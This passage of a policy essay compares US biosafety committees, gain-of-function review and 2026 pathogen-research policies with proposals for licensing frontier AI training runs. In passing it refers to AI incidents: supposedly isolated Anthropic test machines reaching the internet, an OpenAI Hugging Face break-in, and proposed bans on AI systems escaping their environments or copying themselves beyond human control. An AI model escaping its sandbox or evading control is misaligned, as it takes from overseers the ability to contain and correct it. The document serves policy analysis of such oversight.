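The committees' record is hard to assess. The annual report that an institution files with NIH lists the committee's members and their backgrounds, but the NIH Guidelines do not require it to include how many experiments the committee approved or refused, or how long its reviews took. Until 2025, institutions had to release minutes only when someone asked for them, so anyone comparing committees had to request minutes from each institution separately.

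In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked biosafety committees across the United States for their minutes and reported that some had rarely or never met. The group openly opposed the growth of biodefence research, so it was looking for failures, but a committee that can't produce minutes would struggle to show that it had met.

The Sunshine Project also helped to expose an accident at Texas A&M University. In February 2006, a laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the bacteria. The university did not report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until April 2007, after the group had asked for its records. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, described the case in testimony that October.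 By then, the CDC had suspended the university's research on the most dangerous pathogens.

One university's behaviour doesn't show how often accidents go unreported, but the case is troubling because federal law, as well as the conditions of a grant, required the university to report this infection. If the legal duty failed for more than a year, grant conditions alone can hardly guarantee that accidents are reported. Relying on institutions to report their own accidents is also a basic problem, because they may have a reputation to protect and, in this system, funding to lose.

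Local committees may also lack expertise. Finch and Gostin think these committees have limited capacity to deal with ethical questions. They were responding to Cargill, a legal scholar who argues that the RAC used to give the committees specialist advice on new biotechnologies and that NExTRAC did not. An IBC at a large research university can probably find a virologist or an animal specialist nearby, but one at a smaller institution may have to hire consultants, which the Guidelines allow.

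The committees' formal remit also omits some obvious dangers. The Guidelines apply to engineered genetic material, so they cover harmless modified mice but not an experiment with an unmodified deadly virus. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that most committees review other dangerous biology anyway. They deserve credit for doing this voluntarily, but it means that coverage depends on local choice.

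### Opening the records

NIH has since made the committees easier to examine. Institutions must publish the minutes of every meeting held on or after 1 June 2025, once the committee has approved them and removed any confidential material. On that date, NIH also began publishing the names of all committee members, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) show some of what an outsider can now learn. Seven of the committee's 13 members attended a January video meeting scheduled for 90 minutes. For one item, a study of infection with the virus that causes COVID-19, the minutes record which part of the Guidelines it came under, the risk group, the proposed containment and whether the researchers had finished their training. With enough of these documents, someone could measure attendance,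 workload and how often committees disagree about similar experiments.

NIH may also make a larger change. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. The policy would cover all laboratory research with biological hazards to human health, whether or not it involves genetically modified organisms. It would exclude genetically modified plants, which the Guidelines cover. Institutions would need NIH to approve their biosafety arrangements at least every four years, and their committees could approve a project for no more than three years at a time.

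The draft would simplify low-risk work in one way, by allowing the committee to let one or a few members approve certain kinds of experiment. At present the full committee has to handle every review. But these kinds include some mouse experiments that currently require only notifying the committee, so a researcher who can now start at once might have to wait for a colleague's approval.

At the highest level of review, NIH would decide on newly discovered or newly designed agents that have no established risk group, and on the first request to handle a dangerous microbe under weaker containment than usual. The list does not mention drug-resistance experiments, which currently need the NIH director's approval. Some of these might instead fall under the separate federal policy on dangerous pathogen research.

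Accident reporting would change most. An institution would have 24 hours to tell NIH about a suspected laboratory infection, a leak that might endanger the community or any incident in a high-containment laboratory. It would also have to publish reports of minor incidents and NIH's final response to serious ones. Near misses would go into a confidential national database, and NIH could not use that information to punish an institution unless someone had been infected or something had escaped.

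Publishing accident reports lets outsiders check on an institution but gives the institution a reason not to report accidents. Confidential reports are easier to make, but the public never sees them. It seems sensible to publish reports of accidents and keep reports of near misses confidential, although institutions would still decide which was which.

NIH took comments until 19 October. In February, NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the planned date for a final policy, which would take effect six months after publication.

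### An IBC for artificial intelligence

In 2019, Sara Jordan, a public administration scholar then at Virginia Tech, compared institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) with the committees that protect human subjects and laboratory animals. She concluded that IBCs were probably the best model for AI because they were created for a science whose risks were very uncertain.

In Jordan's design, each institution would have an AI research review committee with at least seven human members. Most would contribute technical knowledge, and at least one would come from outside the institution. As the AI's abilities grew, another member would speak "for" it, much as a vet speaks for laboratory animals. The committee would judge each project's risk of harm, but not the quality of its methods or whether AI research was worthwhile.

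She also adapted the four risk groups. Group 1 contains programs that pose no threat to human or animal welfare or decision-making, such as software that adjusts a game to its player. Group 2 includes autocorrect, because it might make people worse at spelling and grammar. Her example for group 3 is a machine that forms emotional bonds, like the robot child in the film *AI*. Group 4 includes superintelligent systems that could copy themselves and escape human control. Researchers with group 1 projects would only have to notify their committee, while those with group 2 projects would need its approval. A federal committee would also review the most serious projects and any plan to deploy a system without a reliable way to shut it down. Classroom demonstrations would be exempt.

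The levels are clear enough, but the risk groups are harder to use than the biological ones. A biologist can usually look up a microbe's group before starting, while an AI developer doesn't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, and may learn which group it belongs in only after the experiment is over. Jordan's groups also mainly concern effects on people's independence and sense of self, so they would be awkward to use for assessing a test of hacking ability. However, she proposes separate review for research with military uses or other potential for misuse.

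Jordan anticipated that the committees in her system could become slow and bureaucratic, that powerful interests could capture them, and that researchers might ignore them if they lacked enough legal authority. She wanted most reviews to be local because she thought the number of projects would overwhelm a single federal commission.

Congress has not created the system. She modelled the federal committee in her plan on NExTRAC, which was new when she wrote and closed six years later.

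### Stanford's experiment with grant money

Stanford University tried a smaller version that needed no new law. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants had to describe in writing the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel of academics from different fields read each statement and could ask for changes. Researchers received no money until they completed the process.

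*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the panel's first year, when it considered 41 proposals, using surveys and interviews with the researchers. Everyone who answered was willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and possible misuse of the results.

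Encouragingly, busy academics didn't resent the process. But the sample was small, and the margin of error on the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging their own work, with no comparison group, so we can't tell from the survey whether the changes made any project safer. Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes. It still covers university research proposals, where a typical project is much less dangerous than a frontier training run and a delay matters much less.

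### When the institution is a company in a race

Stanford could hold back the grant, and NIH can cut off a university's funding, but an AI company that trains its models with money from investors and customers has no such grant to lose. A government could make a review committee a condition of its own contracts with AI companies, but a company that didn't need the contracts could refuse. Several AI companies have promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, which is welcome, but no grant depends on their keeping that promise. Enforcing review at these companies would therefore take something like the HFEA's legal powers instead of the threat of lost funding.

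The conflict of interest is also sharper for a frontier AI developer than for a university. Universities want grants and famous discoveries, so an IBC is never entirely neutral. But a university has hundreds of other projects, so stopping one doesn't threaten the institution. A frontier developer may have only one or two major training runs, and its future may depend on them. If competitors are a few weeks behind, a committee that asks for another month is asking its employer to risk losing the lead.

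The rule that IBC members may not review projects in which they have a direct financial interest would be difficult to apply at AI companies. Many employees own shares, and the next model could affect their value. Applying the rule to these employees would bar most of the people who understand the experiment from reviewing it, but exempting them would leave very few of the people with worrying conflicts of interest excluded. Outside members could help, but they would need access to closely guarded commercial secrets, and the company would have a strong argument for redacting the minutes.

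An advantage of local review is that insiders know the equipment and the people. Biological safety officers make routine inspections, and someone with that job at an AI company might have noticed that Anthropic's supposedly isolated test machines could reach the internet. But inside knowledge isn't always enough to prevent an incident. One OpenAI team had noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and it still happened.

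A government could still divide AI review the same way. Company committees could approve routine experiments, a national body could decide on the most dangerous ones, and a company that hid an accident could lose the right to approve any experiments itself. NIH can threaten this because it has its own staff and half a century of experience with the research. A government that left AI review to companies from the start would have nobody ready to take over.

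## What happened when the US government reviewed dangerous biology experiments one by one?

Local biosafety committees approve most American experiments with engineered microbes. The federal government decided that local approval wasn't enough for the few experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and began to review those projects itself. This is the closest precedent for licensing dangerous-capability research in AI, because in both fields an experiment can create the hazard that scientists want to study.

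### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu occasionally infects people, mostly those who handle poultry, but it doesn't pass easily between people. In 2011 the public learned that two teams with NIH funding had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble ours.

The dispute brought the phrase "gain of function" into common use (Kuiken, 2022, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*). The phrase covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such changes pose no danger to people, and the dispute is about the few that might help a pathogen spread or make it deadlier.

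Supporters of the flu experiments said the work showed which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that a virus would escape or that someone would use the published methods to make a weapon. Parker (2023) told Congress in *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards* that the heads of NIH and its infectious disease institute thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute, also acknowledged that other laboratories might repeat the work without proper safety controls. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the flu researchers stopped voluntarily and did not resume until January 2013.

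In 2004 a National Research Council report listed seven kinds of experiment that should get extra review before going ahead, including making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen more transmissible. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, proposed an oversight system in 2007. Parker says the government did nothing with it until 2012, and acted then only because of the flu studies. The resulting policies covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

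In October 2014, after safety lapses at leading laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one at a time.

### The 2017 framework

The new framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and also likely to cause serious illness or death. It became "enhanced" when scientists increased its transmissibility or its virulence. ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* explains that viruses found in nature did not count, however dangerous they were. (ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and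 Response, is the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews.)

A scientist applied to NIH for a grant as usual, and peer reviewers judged the science. If NIH wanted to fund the project, its staff considered whether the framework applied. At the infectious disease institute, a committee made that decision, and if the framework applied, it let the scientist go through the departmental review, change or remove the part of the work that triggered the review, or submit a new proposal.

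A group of HHS reviewers from several fields judged each project that went forward against eight criteria. The science had to be sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer method could answer the question equally well. The laboratory had to be able to do the work safely and cope with an accident. The remaining criteria covered responsible publication, continuing federal oversight and ethics.

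The group could recommend funding the research, refusing it, or funding it with changes to the experiments or extra safeguards, and the funding agency then decided. The penalty for ignoring the framework was the loss of federal money, so following it was a condition of a grant and not a licence in the HFEA's sense. But looking for a safer alternative is similar to the HFEA asking whether a project needs human embryos.

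Weighing benefits against risks was probably the hardest part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed that it posed safety and security risks. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from such work, though one expert was convinced "beyond a reasonable doubt" that COVID-19 had. Experts still disagree this much after more than a decade, so a review group has no settled answer to rely on.

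### Four projects

From the framework's adoption to July 2025, NIH referred four projects for departmental review. Three became acceptable for funding after the researchers changed them or dropped parts, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the reviewers found no feasible, safer way to answer the same question, but they recommended changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

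The review therefore affected every project it considered, whereas the HFEA cannot show the same for its list of genetic conditions. It is harder to say how long the review took, because the 2014 pause accounted for most of the wait. Two of the projects had passed peer review in 2013, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, but the pause then forced the researchers to spend the money on other work under the same grants. They waited at least four years for a departmental decision.

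Four is a small number. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the older dual-use policies. Most of those would not have made a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show that NIH missed hundreds of cases. The number may be small because pandemic-risk experiments are rare. Researchers may also have redesigned their work to avoid the review, which would be a success for the framework if the new design was safer. Or NIH may have failed to refer projects that it should have.

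### Who noticed, and who could check?

Reviewers saw only the projects that NIH referred to them, so the decision to refer a project mattered more than the review. NIH made that decision after it had judged the science worth funding. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms so that its staff would consistently identify the projects to refer. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

During the pause, the first check on whether it applied to a proposal could be informal. In 2016 a group of NIH scientists considered whether the pause covered coronavirus experiments proposed at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that the members discussed their worries, relied on assumptions and let the work proceed without looking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with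 a strong view on this research. An informal check can still reach the right answer, but nobody outside the agency could have known at the time whether this one had.

Outsiders couldn't judge the departmental review very well either. GAO had asked HHS to publish the reviewers' expertise and explain how they applied the criteria, and HHS hadn't done that by the end of 2025. HHS agencies also gave the White House details of other risky projects and the precautions taken, but didn't publish them. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to.

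A full account of a dangerous experiment could help someone repeat it, which justifies some of this secrecy but not withholding the number of refusals. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO they would support publishing general information about their reviews. An AI regulator would have the same problem with a protocol for testing a model's hacking ability, and could publish totals and general reasons without revealing the methods.

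### A list with the force of law

The United States also has a stricter system, which covers listed pathogens and toxins known as select agents. In the 1990s someone improperly ordered plague bacteria from a supplier, and Parker says prosecutors could charge the buyer only with mail fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transferring 38 select agents. It extended the controls to possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax letter attacks. By 2023 the list had 68 entries.

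Anyone who wants to work with a select agent must register, accept inspections and pass an FBI security check, whoever funds the research. Some experiments, called "restricted experiments", also need federal approval before they start. They include giving a select agent resistance to a useful drug and making engineered DNA that contains genes for the most lethal toxins. Both resemble the top categories in the NIH Guidelines, but the approval requirement here is law and also applies to private companies.

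The programme's annual report gives the number of restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied. These figures are simple to publish and let outsiders see whether the reviewers ever refuse anyone.

A researcher can also find out fairly easily whether the rule applies, by checking a list of agents and a short description of the experiment. But the rule only covers dangers the government has already thought of. The restricted experiments do not include a general category for making a virus spread more easily, which is what the flu researchers had done. HHS can add to the list of agents, and in November 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, it added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19.

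### The 2024 policy and the order to replace it

Criticism of the 2017 framework grew after COVID-19. In February 2022 the government asked the NSABB to evaluate that framework and the dual-use policies, according to NSABB (2023). The board concluded that the definition of an enhanced pathogen was too narrow, because scientists could start with a fairly mild microbe and end up with a dangerous one. It also wanted to remove blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and make the reviews more open.

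Congress ordered the White House to produce a single policy by 29 December 2023, according to PolicyRisk's *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*. The policy came out in May 2024. It combined the dual-use rules with the pandemic rules and sent more experiments to special review, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

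Universities expected the policy to create a lot of extra work. COGR, which represents research institutions, said it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review. Otherwise, both sides received the policy surprisingly well. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, though he was disappointed that the public would still learn so little about the research under review. Scientists who worried about overregulation were also largely optimistic.

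The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order, as quoted by the University of Maine, defines this as research that works on an infectious agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". It covers projects that involve any of the outcomes it lists and could have significant consequences for society. In June NIH ended support for such projects in countries it considered hostile or poorly supervised, and suspended support for the rest.

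Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts called its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

### From reviewing to banning

The replacement arrived in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

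- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening useful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Most of this list would have been familiar to the committee behind the 2004 report, but the treatment of the listed experiments has changed. The 2004 report advised reviewing them, and the 2017 framework let reviewers approve a dangerous experiment if it was worth the risk. The new review body is meant to keep borderline projects from crossing into the forbidden category.

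A project is borderline if it "could potentially" produce a listed outcome, which the policy explains as experts seeing a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. But the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that would put the work under the ban. If virologists give an experiment a 5% chance of making a virus harder to treat, that chance is probably non-trivial, so the project needs review. The policy doesn't make clear whether the risk is also substantial, and the experiment therefore forbidden. It also says that the possible benefits of medical research should be weighed against the harm, but doesn't explain how much benefit would save a project from the ban.

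The government now has one policy instead of several, but the new standard is hard to call clear. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* defends the change on the grounds that the earlier policies were subjective and the new standard is clear.

The policy handles self-classification better. Scientists still judge their own projects first, but they must do so in writing, and an official at their institution must certify the application under penalty of law. The funding agency then checks the scientists' judgment, and the new review body can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said the policy didn't apply. These checks are much stronger than relying on someone at NIH to notice a problem, and an AI regulator could copy them.

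If a scientist reports a borderline project, a committee at the institution must help assess the risks and write a plan for keeping the work out of the forbidden category. A single national body then has 90 days, if feasible, to make a recommendation to the funding agency. It should take no more than 30 days in a public health emergency or a matter of national security. The body must publish its members' names and an annual account of its recommendations, which would address some of the old complaints about secrecy.

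It may also be much busier than its predecessor. NIH alone awards thousands of new grants a year, so auditing even a small share of the negative answers would involve more projects than the four HHS reviewed under the old framework.

Scientists must stop work and report within 24 hours if an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of the forbidden research. Anyone who fails to recognise and report this may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. That penalty makes sense for a scientist who hides a dangerous result, but it is harsh on one who honestly misreads a vague definition. It may also encourage people to avoid the subject.

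### Half the suspended projects were about tuberculosis

Scientists mainly complain that broad definitions have stopped work that could never start a pandemic. The executive order stopped around 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen also stopped.

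The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) argues that ending research in these broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

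These groups could be expected to defend their own field, but Lipsitch has argued for stricter controls for years, so his criticism is more telling. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive."

Supporters reply that an outbreak would hurt people who never agreed to take the risk, so the burden should fall on the researchers. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director says the banned work could significantly endanger American lives. By its own terms, the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and a harmless project that looks suspicious can go to the review body.

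Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a strain that resisted the main drugs would be a serious matter. Some of the suspended projects may well have deserved a review.

But they couldn't get one, because the suspension began before the government had written the new rules or created a body to apply them, and it was still in force in August 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The policy's deadline for creating the body was 18 October, and its two deadlines for guidance are in mid-November and mid-January 2027. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a federally funded research centre will run the review body, and details will follow.

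Much the same thing happened in 2014, when the government stopped the flu experiments and took three years to decide how to approve them. Both times, most of the delay came from having no reviewer, and careful scientists waited along with careless ones. A government licensing AI experiments could avoid this delay by appointing and training reviewers before the ban on unlicensed work takes effect.

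### Private money

The ban applies to federal funding. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must also check its privately funded projects and report any that might be dangerous, but a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A company that doesn't follow them may find it harder to get federal money later, but this only deters companies that might want that money.

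This gap dates back to at least 2023, when a heading in GAO's report *High-Risk Research* described HHS oversight of privately funded work on enhanced pathogens as limited. The 2026 policy states that stopping all such work would need a new law and leaves the options to a government working group. Three bills introduced in Congress in early 2025 would not have closed the gap. One would have banned certain federal grants, and the other two would have created an independent board to approve federal funding for risky research.

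Research done entirely on computers is mostly exempt too, even if the software designs new biological agents. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make one of those agents in the laboratory. A White House group is supposed to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

The select agent rules show that Congress can regulate private laboratories. They also suggest why it has been easier to regulate a list of named pathogens than to regulate experiments by their risk. A company can know for certain whether it has plague bacteria in its freezer, but it can't be nearly as certain that an experiment has no "substantial risk" of making a microbe more dangerous. Under a law covering such experiments, Congress would be asking courts to punish people for misjudging that risk.

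## Who has proposed approving AI training runs or research in advance?

An AI developer can usually predict how much computation a training run will use, even if nobody can predict exactly what the model will be able to do. Most proposals for approving AI work in advance therefore start from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

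### From notice to permission

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the paper at the University of Cambridge, suggests introducing controls in steps. Companies would first have to tell the government about each frontier training run they planned. As models became more capable, companies would also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve particular runs before they started.

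The safety case would probably describe the abilities and risks the developer expected, the developer's information security and its plans for testing the model. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case, or auditors could do the assessment themselves. If the regulator wasn't satisfied that the risk was low enough, the run shouldn't go ahead. Belfield would enforce this partly by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the huge number of advanced chips they need.

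Belfield compares this final step with the approval that regulators require for some high-risk biology and for rocket launches. The biology comparison is weaker than it sounds, at least for the United States, where special review of pandemic-risk experiments was only a condition of federal funding. A rocket launch may be a better match because it is also expensive, planned long in advance and hard to hide.

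He expects the burden of sharing risk assessments with the government to be small, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year after a lot of internal planning. His argument is plausible for pretraining but less so for the reinforcement learning that follows, which is where the trouble at OpenAI began.

Belfield doesn't name the regulator, set a deadline for its decision or describe an appeals process. He admits that his plans would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

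### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that GPT-4 would have crossed. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for managing the risks, including how they would shut down a system that became too dangerous.

Data centres and cloud providers would need a separate compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. This requirement would be broad, since a data centre at exactly that limit would take over three years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. A new application would get automatic approval if it closely resembled an approved one and wasn't much more capable.

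In the American version, commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would run the regulator, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. In the British version, ControlAI would turn AISI into a statutory regulator, and applicants would have to match the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Neither version gives the regulator a time limit, or explains how it would refuse an application or what the applicant could do next.

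ControlAI would ban AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving other AI systems. These bans would apply with or without a licence, even to models below the threshold. Developers already use AI to do AI research, so the ban on improving other AI systems would outlaw part of their daily work. ControlAI would also forbid any system for which nobody can make a robust safety case, but a drafting error in the American version reverses this rule and permits only systems that have no safety case.

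The ban on escape would have covered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but the training licence would probably not have prevented it, because the company could not have mentioned in its plan a software flaw it didn't know about.

### A licence for each stage

In the Lawfare article *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, sets out options for requiring a licence at three stages of making a frontier model: assembling the hardware, training and deployment. If all three required one, Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

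A government could instead issue one licence before development began and attach conditions to everything that followed. Or it could require a licence only for deployment, but refuse it to a company that had trained the model carelessly. Under this second option, companies would not have to wait for approval before training, and those that hoped to sell their models would still have a reason to train them safely. But it would not cover models meant only for internal use.

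Smith's development licence would require good security and regular tests for dangerous abilities during training. Some of these requirements could be standing rules for the developer, with no official judging a protocol for each run. He considers the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency as possible licensers. He thinks speed may be the agency's most important quality, but he suggests no deadline and doesn't discuss what would happen after a refusal.

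### An FDA for AI?

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually mean approving finished products. But a company also needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration before it can study a new drug in people, and that requirement is closer to an experiment licence.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the idea more sceptically than most of its supporters do. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before taking its next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Companies run more tests under this system than they otherwise would. They also have a reason to behave well, because most of their future profit depends on products that the same regulator has yet to judge. An AI developer that expects to seek approval for its next model should have the same incentive.

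This approach is hard to apply at the start of a training run, because an AI developer has no model to test until training is under way. A drug company can test a molecule on animals before asking to give it to people. The AI developer could submit results from smaller or older models, or the regulator could let training start and require a second approval partway through, based on tests of the partly trained model.

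Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make drug approval workable and doubt that frontier AI meets them. A molecule is fairly stable, while a developer can change what a model does with further training or new software around it. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. Tests also tend to cover only the disasters people have already imagined. For example, regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a steep enough fall in house prices.

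Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the tests it asks for. Within five years, the makers of a group of drugs approved in 2008 had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

The paper comes closest to the question of experiment licences in its discussion of theft, which is a bigger worry for an unreleased model than for a failed drug. Because of this risk, it raises the question of whether a large training run should itself need approval, but does not answer it.

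Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. American drug law began in 1906 by letting regulators act only once a medicine was on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with reporting and better tests. Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that this gradual approach has a weakness, because some AI accidents might be too severe to learn from. The incidents of 2026 support the approach a little, since they caused modest damage and regulators learned something from them, but a first accident could be much worse.

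### Treaties that would ban most of it

Belfield would extend his national system abroad through an international agency, which would check whether each country regulated frontier training properly. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. Those that passed could still let their companies train very large models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4 used about 20 times that much. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training large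 models across widely scattered chips. The research ban matters because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

An international technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and some other uses. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to report their plans, hand over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give inspectors access to the data. The body could refuse a run if it didn't get enough access. A run would count as approved if the body didn't reply within 30 days (known as tacit approval), but the body could extend that deadline. It could also pause a run that showed worrying signs.

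So the same draft contains both a ban with exceptions and a licensing system. The two can look identical in law, since each forbids anyone to start without permission. But a licensing authority expects to approve work that meets its tests, and it should be able to explain its refusals. Under a ban, the work is presumed to be unacceptable, and even a careful, well-run project is refused unless it falls within an exception. British embryo law also has both, with licences for gene editing and a flat ban on keeping embryos past 14 days.

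Under Belfield's plan, a frontier developer could earn permission to train by doing better safety work, but under MIRI's draft it would generally have to wait for governments to change the ban. MIRI's draft is the most detailed of these plans for reviewing individual runs, but it applies that review to models far below the frontier.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July with bipartisan support. Under the bill, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, a requirement that at first glance resembles a training licence.

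But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It doesn't describe the training run, and the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement because the run looks dangerous. The bill therefore requires registration rather than approval, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for companies that don't register. A company also has 90 days to register after it first qualifies as a large developer. Starting a frontier run can make it qualify, so it could begin its first one before filing anything.

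The bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it decides whether to train one.

Several other duties would apply before release:

- Large developers would send the government a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.
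- All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, including loss of control of a model.
- The very largest developers would hire an independent verification organisation to assess their safety work and report at least every six months.

The verification organisations would need a government licence, so the bill licenses the inspectors and not the experiments.

At release, the developer would publish a report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments. Nobody would have to approve the release first.

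The strongest control over training is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. If the developer challenged a provisional order, the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported it. An experiment licence instead requires the applicant to persuade the authority before starting.

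The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including a requirement to get approval before training a model, if the requirement's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it, California probably could not create its own licence for frontier training runs.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. The White House isn't asking for a development licence either. Its 2 June executive order, quoted by the Center for American Progress, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models, though the administration has since controlled some releases informally.

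### What the rivals offer

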